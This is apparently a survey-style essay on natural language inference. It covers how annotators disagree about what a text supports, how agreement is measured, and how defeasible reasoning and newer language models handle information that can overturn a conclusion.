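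In *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), annotators watched news videos and gave each claim a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. They were told to ignore whether a claim was plausible in general and consider only whether the video provided evidence for it. They were to give 0 per cent both to claims the video contradicted and to claims unrelated to it.

These numbers are not probabilities, because the numbers for a statement and its denial don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a video of the Notre-Dame fire gives no evidence about whether the mayor of Paris was in the city that evening. Under the instructions, "the mayor was in the city" and "the mayor was not in the city" both get 0 per cent. A system that treated these numbers as probabilities would rate both statements as certainly false, though one of them must be true.

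The annotators rated something closer to support, with some completeness mixed in, since the middle of the scale is for claims that the video partly matches. An unrelated claim gets 0 per cent on this scale, whereas a claim that a text leaves open can get almost any rating on Chen and colleagues' scale, as the microphone example showed. The study nevertheless trained one model on both Chen and colleagues' ratings and support scores that another model had generated for the training videos.

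The support scale handles the raffle well. A video of John buying his ticket is no evidence about the draw, so "John lost" should get a score near zero, as Korman and colleagues would want. But John can't use that score to decide whether to plan around winning, because that decision depends on the probability of winning. A system could keep both the score and the probability, and reply that the video doesn't show the draw, but that with one ticket in a million he almost certainly lost.

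## Do readers agree on what follows from a text?

Dagan and colleagues defined entailment by what a human would "typically" infer, and Chen and colleagues averaged two or three people's ratings to estimate how likely a hypothesis is. Both methods assume that readers mostly agree. If they don't, there may be no typical inference, and the average rating may not match anyone's view.

People who build datasets have usually treated disagreement between annotators as noise. They assume that each pair has one right label, that a few annotators miss it, and that a majority vote or an average recovers it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption in 2019.

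### Fifty ratings for each pair

They drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets, and no sentence had more than 20 words:

- SNLI, the image-caption collection by Bowman and colleagues
- MNLI, a similar collection whose premises also come from fiction, letters and telephone conversations
- RTE2, from the second PASCAL contest, mostly news
- JOCI, which is about common-sense inferences
- DNC, which tests particular features of language, such as what a verb implies

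Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them only a few sentences of instructions and three examples, because they wanted to know what people infer without detailed guidance. They then discarded the ratings of 14 people whose answers correlated unusually weakly with everyone else's, and of 37 people who had given too few usable ratings. They kept 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. Because some people use the ends of a slider more than others, they also rescaled each person's ratings to a common average and spread.

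If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the right answer, wider for harder pairs. If readers fall into camps, there should be two or more humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture of one or more bell curves. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings. Without this check, the mixture would have an unfair advantage because it can treat a few stray ratings as a camp.

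For most pairs, the mixture model used only one curve, and the two models did equally well. When it used more than one, it usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the groups of readers were real. In 20 per cent of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. Readers disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. They also disagreed about whether "confess that" commits the writer to the truth of the confession, which is the kind of question Nairn and colleagues tried to settle with their list of verbs.

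The one-answer assumption therefore held for about four pairs in five. The other fifth are harder to interpret, because the instructions didn't specify how strong an inference had to be. Their example for the middle of the slider was a hypothesis the text gives no information about (the hair colour of the woman on the beach). A rater who thought a hypothesis likely but unstated could reasonably put it in the middle or well towards "true", so two people who understood the text in the same way and thought the hypothesis equally likely could have rated it differently.

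### More context did not help

Readers might disagree because isolated sentences leave out context, which each reader imagines differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a broader or narrower term, an opposite, or another member of the same category. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the premise in its full paragraph.

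| What raters saw | Variance of the ratings | Gain from allowing several curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The variance, which measures how widely the ratings are spread, rose at each step. For example, people who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still thought it left the matter open.

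Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people given little context fall back on shared default meanings, while a paragraph gives them more material for guesses about the world and the writer's purpose. They call the experiment exploratory and note a confound, since a paragraph takes more effort to read and tired or inattentive raters give more scattered answers. But they argue that random variation would spread the answers out without splitting them into separate groups, so the last column is the better evidence.

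That reply works for the step from words to sentences, where the gain from allowing several curves nearly doubled, but not for the step to paragraphs, where the gain hardly changed and the difference was not statistically significant. The extra variance there could be due mostly to effort. The experiment shows that adding context doesn't reliably reduce disagreement, but it doesn't show that context makes camps more common once people have a whole sentence. The paragraphs were also just the text that surrounded the sentence in Wikipedia. Context that bears directly on the question, such as Ali's train journey to Marseille, might well lead readers to agree.

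### A hundred labels for each item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the three usual categories but collected many more labels per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in total. SNLI and MNLI supplied 3,113 of the items, and the rest come from a task in which people choose the better of two explanations for a story. To keep out careless workers, they gave all workers an entry test and a training round, then mixed easy items with known answers into the real ones and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75 per cent of the easy items right.

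Nie and colleagues took only SNLI and MNLI items on which just three of the five original annotators had agreed. With the new labels, the most popular label changed for 25 per cent of the SNLI items and 32 per cent of the MNLI items. These changes amount to only about 4 and 5 per cent of the full sets from which the items came. In a pilot, they also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five annotators had agreed. These new labels mostly agreed too. Their average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone gives the same label, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items on which only three annotators had agreed.

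Some of the contested items received nearly unanimous labels when 100 new ones were collected. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators had accepted the hypothesis, but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neutral". In another item, a man's hands are cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he is preparing to fire. Three of the original five had labelled this neutral, but 94 of the 100 new labels were "entailment".

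Neither inference is certain, since the woman could be listening to a podcast and the man could be checking that his pistols work. The instructions defined entailment as "definitely correct", so a strict reader should have rejected both. People seem to have judged what was "definitely" correct by how easily they could think of an exception. Readers can therefore agree strongly about particular cases without following the instructions they were given.

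Readers stayed divided on other items. Given the premise that a person is gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, 50 people accepted that the person is "falling to safety" and 50 called that statement neutral.

### Ten reasons for disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined by hand 450 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and 60 others on which the original annotators had reached no majority. They found ten reasons for disagreement and grouped them into three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and habits of the annotators. The table gives a shortened example of each reason and the number of the 450 items it applied to. Some items had more than one reason.

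| Reason | Premise | Hypothesis | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain meaning** | | | |
| Likely but unstated | "It's absurd," says the narrator, and Sir James nods. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 165 |
| Meaning of a word | Technological advances come in waves. | Advances in electronics come in waves. | 124 |
| Implicature | Some of the most authentic papyrus is on sale in one village. | Authentic papyrus is on sale only there. | 24 |
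| Garbled text | "profit rather" | Our profit has not been good. | 22 |
| Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed. | 12 |
| **Gaps in the guidelines** | | | |
| Same person or event? | Nur Jahan's father was Mughal prime minister. | Her husband Jahangir was Mughal prime minister. | 75 |
| Hypothesis is a question | Do you have small kids? | Do you have any children? | 15 |
| Which time? | They cannot restrict a product's release after it is issued. | They cannot restrict its release. | 12 |
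| **Annotators' habits** | | | |
| Ignoring a small addition | 58 per cent of the beds are empty. | 58 per cent are empty, said the report. | 51 |
| Matching words | In the townsfolk's mouths, it sounds convincing. | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing. | 8 |

None of the ten reasons is simply a difference in background knowledge. The closest is the first and most common, which Jiang and de Marneffe call "probabilistic enrichment". To accept that Sir James agrees, a reader has to know that a nod usually means agreement and consider "usually" good enough. Of the 100 labels for this item, 63 were "entailment" and 35 were "neutral".

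Knowledge affects some of the other categories too. In one item about the meaning of a word, readers must decide whether a place that holds about 40,000 people holds "many", and their answers may depend on whether they know how large stadiums usually are. The Nur Jahan item is filed under guidelines because Jahangir and his father-in-law could have been prime minister at different times. But a reader who knows that Jahangir was the Mughal emperor can reject the hypothesis without considering that possibility. Only 31 of 100 people rejected it, 45 called it neutral and 24 accepted it.

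The two people who sorted the items both had graduate training in linguistics, and they agreed fairly well. However, they inferred the reasons from the sentences and did not ask the original annotators. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) used data in which annotators had explained their own labels and other researchers had sorted the explanations. For about half of the 498 items, at least one explanation relied on world knowledge or on what the writer implied. For about a fifth, at least one cited a conflict in logical structure.

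Choi also found that logical words such as "not", "most" and "only" explained just 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Readers who disagree about a text apparently seldom disagree about logic, although the data included only items that the original annotators had found contentious.

### Unsure readers and divided readers

Averages like those of Chen and colleagues don't show whether readers are unsure or disagree with each other. Two invented items illustrate why this matters. In each, ten readers give the probability that the answer is yes.

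The first text says that Priya and Tom tossed a coin to decide who would wash up, and the question is whether Priya washed up. All ten readers say 0.5.

The second text says that a clinic opened biweekly in May, and the question is whether it opened more than four times that month. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. Five readers think of the first meaning and answer 1, and the other five think of the second and answer 0, so the average is again 0.5.

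The readers of the first item agree that the text doesn't answer the question, and they would need a new fact to answer it. A good reply would say that the text doesn't report the toss. The readers of the second item all think the text answers the question, but they disagree about the answer. A good reply there would be yes if the clinic opened twice a week and no if it opened every two weeks. A system that received only the average couldn't choose between these two kinds of reply.

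The three NLI labels would separate the two items, because the first would get ten "neutral" labels and the second would get five "entailment" and five "contradiction" labels. But readers who would give the same rating can still choose different labels. Suppose that every reader thinks it 80 per cent likely that Sir James agreed, and that six in ten consider that enough for "entailment". The labels would then split 60 to 40.

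Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that for such items the share of "entailment" labels can stand for one person's degree of belief. This would be right if people chose labels in proportion to their beliefs, but it seems more natural to suppose that each person chooses "entailment" when their confidence passes some threshold. If so, the 63 "entailment" labels show only that 63 people were sure enough to pass their own thresholds. They could all have been 80 per cent sure that Sir James agreed, or all 95 per cent sure.

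Real readers who are unsure agree less closely than those in the coin example. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, made 210 items from 105 questions in an older test of common-sense reasoning. Each item has a hypothesis that is only more or less likely, such as that someone whose bike had a flat tyre pumped air into it. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each hypothesis from 0 to 100, after five practice items with feedback and with a guide to what the numbers meant. They agreed most about hypotheses they found very likely or very unlikely. They did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item.

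However, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of separate camps on any item. They suggest that people may not split sharply if researchers choose suitable items. The practice and the guide may also have helped prevent a split. With fewer than 30 ratings per item, a small second camp would be easy to miss. Still, when 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings put the items in almost the same order, so a group's ratings can be very predictable even when its members disagree about a single item.

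### Telling ambiguity from error

Some labels are wrong and should not be preserved as a point of view. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, say that researchers have no established way to separate disagreement caused by an ambiguous text from disagreement caused by vague guidelines or annotators' habits. They want systems to look for ambiguity first, write out each possible meaning, and then judge what follows from each. For the clinic, that would mean judging two unambiguous sentences, each with a clear answer.

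One partial method is to ask annotators for their reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes how annotators for the VariErr dataset explained their labels and then, in a second round, judged whether each explanation supported its label. By Choi's counts, 333 items received more than one label in the first round, and 117 of these (35 per cent) had at least one label that failed the second-round check.

Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, checked 100 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI for labels that would be wrong under almost any interpretation. Only four items had more than 10 such labels out of their 100, and none had more than 16. The two results are compatible, since one bad label puts an item among the 35 per cent. Together they suggest that mistakes affect many items but make up a fairly small share of the labels. However, the test was generous, and Zhou, Nie and Bansal had built ChaosNLI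 themselves.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the rule applied. In the item about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 people accepted the hypothesis even though the premise mentions no report. All 97 were wrong by Zaenen's commitment rule, because the premise's author could fairly deny mentioning a report. Jayaweera and Dorr treat accepting such small additions as a natural difference between readers, but the habit of matching words as a probable source of error. Someone who uses NLI labels to check summaries for invented details would have to treat both as errors.

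### Is a strict standard easier to agree on?

Supporters of strict entailment might hope that it makes annotators more consistent, because whether a conclusion *must* be true seems less a matter of opinion than whether it is likely. The AQUAINT questions that annotators at Stanford University relabelled in 2006 allow a rough test. The two annotators of each question chose the same one of five labels, ranging from "yes" to "no", for 251 of the 356 questions, or 70.5 per cent.

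Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck. If each annotator had kept to the same overall number of each label but assigned them at random, the two would still have agreed on about 24 per cent of the questions. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

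Kappa here is (0.705 − 0.241) / (1 − 0.241), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8 before they call labels reliable.

The group published a full table of the labels each annotator chose, so we can work out how often the two would have disagreed if they had only two labels to choose from. Of the five original labels, a strict judge would accept only "yes", and a lenient judge would also accept "likely".

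| Grouping of the labels | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five separate | 105 | 70.5% | 0.61 |
| "Yes" against the rest | 45 | 87.4% | 0.73 |
| "Yes" or "likely" against the rest | 38 | 89.3% | 0.78 |

The strict line produced slightly more disagreement, but the difference is only seven questions and could easily be due to chance. It also reverses for negative answers, where separating "no" from the rest gives 16 disagreements and separating "no" or "unlikely" from the rest gives 20. We can conclude only that the strict line was not easier to agree on in this small sample of trained annotators. Crowd workers might agree more or less often.

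Agreement varied far more between sets of questions than between the two lines. The annotators agreed on 92 per cent of the questions from Arizona State University but only 52 per cent of those from Brandeis University. For the Arizona questions, one annotator chose "likely" 13 times, and the other chose it for 12 of those 13. For the PARC questions, one chose it four times and the other seven, but never for the same question. Different people labelled these two sets, so we can't tell whether the questions or the annotators caused the difference. But the Arizona result shows that two people can share a sense of what "likely" means.

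In 93 of the 105 disagreements, the two labels were adjacent on the scale, such as "yes" and "likely" or "likely" and "unknown". The group thought clearer guidelines would very likely raise kappa above 0.8 for the lenient line.

### Whether models can predict the spread

If human labels vary in a repeatable way, a model could in principle predict the variation. Nie and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of people who chose each label with the probability a model gave it. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the labels from two separate groups of 100 people differed by only 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The best model of 2020 differed from the human labels by 0.22 on SNLI. On MNLI, every model differed by more than 0.3, and giving each label a probability of one third would have done slightly better.

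Later models came closer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models all beat the equal-thirds guess and that larger models matched people better, though all remained much further from the human labels than a second group of people would be. They also examined 40 of the largest Llama model's MNLI answers that had been marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. Some answers marked right were just as debatable. For example, one item has the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The official label is "contradiction", presumably because the speaker has just said sorry, and the model gave the same answer. But only 40 of 100 people chose that label, while 48 said that the hypothesis follows.

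Kamath and colleagues asked each of eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for a likelihood 30 times per item. The models rarely gave medium likelihoods, and their answers almost never varied as much as people's did. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought their spread closer to that of people's answers, but the two still differed.

This is a slightly odd test of whether a model can predict disagreement, because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people. We wouldn't expect one person to reproduce the range of opinion in a crowd. Asking the model how 30 readers would divide would be a more direct test. The result does show that we can't learn how much readers disagree by asking one model the same question repeatedly.

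Comparing different models may be more useful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided human annotators, and that their disagreements with people were concentrated in the same texts. The studies involved a range of classification tasks, but the method should carry over to answerability. A developer could use several models to find contested questions and send those to human readers. The models' labels would be a poor substitute for the readers' own, however. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) sums up recent research as finding that the spread of model labels only partly matches the spread of human labels.

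### Keep the spread or tighten the instructions

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose treating the whole distribution of human judgements as the label. A model would then score well on the Sir James example by predicting about 63 per cent "entailment" and 35 per cent "neutral", and its users could decide how to handle the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues add that this matters most when a system advises someone on a serious decision. For example, if a model summarises testimony for a jury, the jurors should know that a third of readers would not make an inference the summary contains.

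This proposal has at least one advantage over a majority vote, since it doesn't turn a 50-50 split into a confident label. Someone who wants to predict how the public will read a headline or a warning notice needs to know about such splits. But collecting the labels is expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents a label, so 100 labels for each of SNLI's 570,000 pairs could cost nearly $3 million.

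The main objection is that much of the spread may come from unclear instructions rather than from the texts. People who don't know whether a "likely" inference is enough will each choose their own rule, and the distribution will partly reflect those choices. Jayaweera and Dorr think that clearer instructions could typically resolve disagreements caused by gaps in the guidelines, which affected roughly a fifth of the items by the classification above. But clearer instructions should also help with the largest category, inferences that are likely but unstated. If the instructions said how strong an inference must be, annotators would know how to label a nod that probably means agreement.

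The best evidence that instructions can greatly affect agreement comes from a different task, identifying hate speech. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) compared three groups of annotators. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that used its own judgement, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. This suggests that a one-sentence definition of entailment or of sufficient context may do little to make annotators consistent, and that they need rulings on particular kinds of cases.

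Even detailed instructions may not produce agreement. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) asked people about sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "I started a new book", which could mean reading or writing it. Three people labelled each of 76 pairs of a sentence and a hypothesis, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.24). For a sentence saying that a young man "finished his case", the hypothesis was that he finished *pleading* it. One annotator accepted this, one called it neutral, and one said that it contradicted the text, perhaps after picturing a man packing a suitcase.

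Elazar and colleagues partly blame the disagreement on the short, loose instructions that are usual in such work. But when they labelled some of the pairs themselves, they agreed about as poorly as the crowd workers, and they are unlikely to have misunderstood their own task. They attribute this to readers finding it hard to think of a second meaning once they have settled on one. An instruction to answer "neutral" when a text is ambiguous doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the ambiguity. They suggest letting annotators discuss their answers, so that they can hear about meanings they missed.

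A bad rule can also produce high agreement. Annotators told to call every question unanswerable would agree perfectly. The spread of answers under loose instructions can help improve a rule, because it shows where readers are likely to depart from it. If 97 per cent of people ignore "said the report", for instance, the guidelines should specify whether that is allowed.

For judging answerability, it therefore seems best for a dataset's makers to first tell annotators which knowledge they may use and how strong an inference must be, with worked examples. They should then keep any remaining disagreement, along with short explanations from the annotators. In the Paulson example, a split under loose instructions could mean that some readers didn't know when Flag Day is, some doubted the party was on the anniversary, or some shared that doubt but thought it too small to matter. Instructions that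 supply the date and ask for the most likely answer would remove the first and third causes. Any remaining split would show how many readers think the party was probably on another day.

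## Can an answer count as given if new information could overturn it?

Instructions that ask for the most likely answer allow answers that one more sentence could overturn. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The drinking glass fell". Most readers would conclude that the glass broke. They would drop that conclusion, but still believe that the glass fell, if they learned that it fell onto a pile of laundry.

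Reasoning is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the condition in symbols: if the premises Σ support φ, then Σ combined with any further premises Σ′ also supports φ. Deduction is monotonic. For example, "Pat is a bachelor" entails that Pat is unmarried, whatever else we learn about Pat. The reasoning about the glass is *non-monotonic*, because adding the information about the laundry removes the conclusion.

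Adding sentences to a text never removes a supported answer under a strict standard, though a sentence that contradicts the text can support a rival answer. Under a lenient standard, one extra sentence can make an answerable question unanswerable.

### A default rule at work

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a logic for such conclusions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, his *default rules* allow a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else one knows, including whatever one has concluded from the default rules themselves. Each rule has a prerequisite that the reader must already accept, a consistency check, and a conclusion. For the glass, the rule might be:

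a glass fell : it broke / it broke

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, which the text supplies. The part between the colon and the slash is the check. Nothing the reader accepts implies that the glass did not break, so the check succeeds and she may conclude that it broke.

Suppose the text then adds that Maria picked up the glass undamaged. The reader can now deduce that it did not break, so the check fails and the rule no longer applies. The answer changes to "no", which the reader gets from the new sentence, not from the rule.

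The laundry is harder to handle. A glass can break on a pile of laundry, so the extra sentence doesn't contradict "it broke", and the rule as written would still apply. One remedy is to add the normal circumstances to the check:

a glass fell : it broke and it landed on something hard / it broke

Laundry isn't hard, so the check now fails, and the reader can't conclude anything either way. But the new rule still goes wrong if the glass is made of a durable material or fell only an inch. Reiter's logic shows how a fact blocks a conclusion, but someone has to think of the exceptions in advance, and nobody can list them all.

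### Two ways to defeat a conclusion

Philosophers use the term *defeater* for information that makes someone give up a defeasible conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, but not to believe the opposite.

In his example, someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some swans are not white, which rebuts her conclusion. Then Simon, whom she considers very reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony but doesn't show that he is wrong, since an incompetent person can be right by luck. She can then return to her original conclusion.

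In question answering, the two kinds of defeater require different replies. The undamaged glass rebuts "yes", so the right answer is "no", while the laundry mainly undercuts "yes", so the right reply is that the text doesn't settle the matter. A system that recorded only that "yes" had been defeated couldn't choose between these replies.

Reasons can also defeat each other. Suppose we are in a windowless room, and Jones, who is reliable, tells us that it is raining. Smith, equally reliable, tells us that it isn't. If we treat each report as a default rule, whichever we apply first blocks the other, so Reiter's logic allows two incompatible sets of conclusions. Pollock recommends believing neither report, and calls this *collective defeat*.

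He treats lotteries the same way, which helps explain why Korman and colleagues rejected "John lost the raffle". The odds are an equally good reason to think that each of the other tickets lost, and if they all lost, John's won. Together, the reasons about the other tickets therefore rebut the reason to think John's lost.

### Asking people for defeaters

Rudinger and colleagues collected defeaters on a large scale. They call a hypothesis defeasible if some *update*, consistent with the premise, would make a person think the hypothesis less likely. They call such an update a weakener, and they call an update that makes the hypothesis seem more likely a strengthener. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. "The men are studying a tour map" is a weakener, and "The dog is a sheep dog" is a strengthener.

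They used image captions from Bowman and colleagues' collection, descriptions of everyday events, and statements of social norms such as "It is good to respect your parents". The 230 people who passed a qualifying test wrote the updates, five to each item. An update could not contradict the premise, repeat either sentence, or simply deny the hypothesis. Three people then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". For the captions, their ratings matched the writer's intention for 90 per cent of the strengtheners but only 77 per cent of the weakeners.

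The collection has about 231,000 updates. Rudinger and colleagues used it to test whether language models could recognise the direction of an update and write updates of their own:

| Source | Items | Updates | Recognising direction: model / people | Writing a successful update: model / people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 9,986 | 92,298 | 82% / 84% | 64% / 83% |
| Everyday events | 24,000 | 42,980 | 78% / 78% | 62% / 78% |
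| Social norms | 9,854 | 95,798 | 86% / 88% | 68% / 87% |

Models in 2020 could recognise a defeater about as well as people but were much worse at thinking of one. However, they often didn't need the premise to tell whether an update strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. On the captions, a model that saw only the hypothesis and the update was right 80 per cent of the time, and one that saw only the update was right 65 per cent of the time. Some of this must come from habits in how people write weakeners. Some is also to be expected, since learning that Tweety is a penguin is enough to conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, whether or not we already knew that Tweety was a bird.

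The study is weaker evidence about answerability than its size suggests. Annotators had already labelled nearly all the caption hypotheses "neutral", meaning that they did not follow. The updates therefore show that new facts can make an open hypothesis more or less likely, but not how often they overturn an answer that readers had accepted. The definition is also very broad, because some possible fact would weaken almost any hypothesis that isn't strictly entailed. The published data, *Defeasible-NLI*, include cases where people said they could not write an update. The experiments left these cases out, but they might be a better guide to which answers readers find secure.

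### What newer models do with an update

Later models are better at recognising direction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) report in *NLI under the Microscope* that GPT-4o classified 92.6 per cent of the caption updates correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent for people. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because the model had only two labels to choose from. The people could also call an update neutral, and the human figure seems to count neutral answers, or failures to agree, as mistakes.

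Srikanth and Rudinger also split each hypothesis into its component claims. In one item, a person is sweeping a pavement near a rubbish truck, and the hypothesis is that the garbage man is sweeping up where the can spilled. The update that the person is wearing a city uniform strongly supports the claim that he is a garbage man, but has no bearing on whether there is a can. GPT-4o correctly judged the update's effect on only 77 per cent of the component claims. Accuracy dropped partly because this task adds a third option, "no effect", which makes it harder. But even when the model misjudged the claim that the update most affected, it was right about the whole hypothesis 75.5 per cent of the time. A correct judgement of an update's effect on the whole hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood what the update changes.

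*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang 2026) measures how far an update moves a model's probability. On average, all 15 model set-ups moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the movement was smaller when the prompt introduced the update with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. That seems reasonable, since a report can be false, but the wording also made some models move in the wrong direction more often. We can't tell whether the movements were the right size, because Rudinger and colleagues' data record only the correct direction.

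A model can also recognise a defeater without withdrawing its answer. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules about invented things, so that background knowledge could not help, and then added facts one at a time. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model labelled the fact "weakening" 95 per cent of the time but gave the correct new answer only 20 per cent of the time. In ordinary English a weakened conclusion can still stand, but this test's rules required the models to withdraw it. For one model, Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning reduced the gap between accuracy on supporting facts and lower accuracy on defeating ones from 67 percentage points to about one.

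Irrelevant facts cause a different problem. In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) told models that cats sleep in trees and that a "Wumox" is a cat, then added further facts. Llama 3 almost never recognised that a fact such as "Dogs do not sleep in trees" made no difference to whether Wumoxes do. GPT-4o nearly always recognised this, but it also dismissed the supporting fact that leopards, which are cats, sleep in trees. Dismissing the leopard fact is arguably defensible, because the general rule about cats already leads us to expect it.

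### Doubt about the meaning and doubt about the world

The laundry changes our view of what happened to the glass, but other defeaters change our view of what the writer meant. Korman and colleagues take an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, in which a boy cuts down a tree's trunk, makes a boat from it and sails away. The passage continues, "And the tree was happy." A reader who stops there can answer that the tree was happy, but the next sentence, "But not really," overturns that answer.

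Sarcasm works similarly. "Bill is so responsible" normally supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible, but not if the writer has just said that he was late for a meeting because he again forgot to set his alarm. Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is itself non-monotonic.

Korman and colleagues treat a literal contradiction differently. In a court deposition, a witness says that she and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30 pm, and later says that they were at the gym at that time. Korman and colleagues hold that the first statement still follows from the transcript because the witness meant it literally, even if she was lying or mistaken. By the same reasoning, the second follows too. The transcript therefore supports two incompatible answers about where they were, and a good reply would report both.

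Cancelled implicatures also belong with doubts about meaning. Rudinger and colleagues describe a guest who says a cake looks delicious. We take this as a request for a slice until the guest mentions a food allergy. We then learn that the remark was not a request, but nothing new about how the cake looks.

The guidelines Stanford University's annotators followed in 2006 used this distinction to separate "likely" from "yes" and "unknown". They tied "likely" mainly to uncertainty about what the passage means, rather than whether the events happened. In the Paulsons item, for instance, the doubt was about the word "celebrated".

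This makes sense given the guidelines' aim of recording the answer a normal reader would reach from the passage. Writers choose words that readers will understand, so the most natural reading is good evidence of what a writer meant. Her words are much weaker evidence about events she doesn't report, such as what happened to the glass after it fell. If her meaning is clear but the fact is still open, "unknown" seems the better label.

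The two kinds of doubt can overlap. Suppose the text is "The drinking glass fell. Maria went to get a broom." We conclude that the glass broke because we know about glasses and brooms, and also because we assume the writer mentioned the broom to lead us to that conclusion. Our conclusion is therefore partly a guess about the world and partly an interpretation of the text.

### Could readers do without such steps?

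The best argument against accepting answers that new information could overturn is that they could be false even if everything in the text is true. Two stories could begin "The drinking glass fell", with the glass shattering in one and bouncing in the other. A reader can't tell from that sentence which story she has. If she answers that the glass broke and cites the sentence, she is crediting the writer with something she supplied herself.

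Whether new information could overturn an answer also matters in practice, because search systems often cut passages out of longer documents. If an answer follows deductively from a passage, nothing in the rest of the document can remove that support. But a sentence the system left out could defeat an answer that the passage only makes plausible.

But new information can overturn even a direct statement. In *The Giving Tree*, the statement that the tree was happy is followed by "But not really." If a passage ended just before those words, a reader who refused every defeasible step couldn't accept that the tree was happy, because she would first have to rule out irony. So even the strict standard depends on the defeasible assumption that writers mean what they write.

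The best argument for counting such an answer as given is that reading depends on many other inferences that new information could overturn. In *Interpretation as Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues describe interpretation as finding the best explanation of why a text would be true, a kind of inference they call *abduction*. If every p is q, and A is q, we can infer by abduction that A is p, because that would explain why A is q. They acknowledge that this "is not valid", since something else might explain it equally well.

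One of their examples is "John walked into the room. The chandelier shone brightly." The first sentence doesn't mention a chandelier, so the reader has to work out which one the writer means. Their program uses the background knowledge that rooms have lights and that a light with many fixtures is a chandelier. It works backwards from the chandelier to a light with many fixtures, and from the light to a room. The first sentence mentions a room, so the program only has to assume that the room's light has many fixtures.

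The program gives each assumption a cost and looks for a low-cost interpretation. Assuming that a new chandelier exists would cost $10, because writers normally use "the" for things that readers can identify. The connection to the room lowers that cost. If being a light and having many fixtures each carried a weight of 0.6, as the conditions do in another example, assuming only the fixtures would cost 0.6 times $10, or $6.

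They developed the program for reports of machine breakdowns, such as "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm". The reader has to infer that the alarm responds to low oil pressure and that "after" means after the alarm sounded. If asked whether the alarm had sounded, nearly everyone would say yes based on the report. But the words would also fit a crew that disengaged the compressor after installing an alarm. A judge who rejected every inference that new information could overturn would have to conclude that the report doesn't answer the question.

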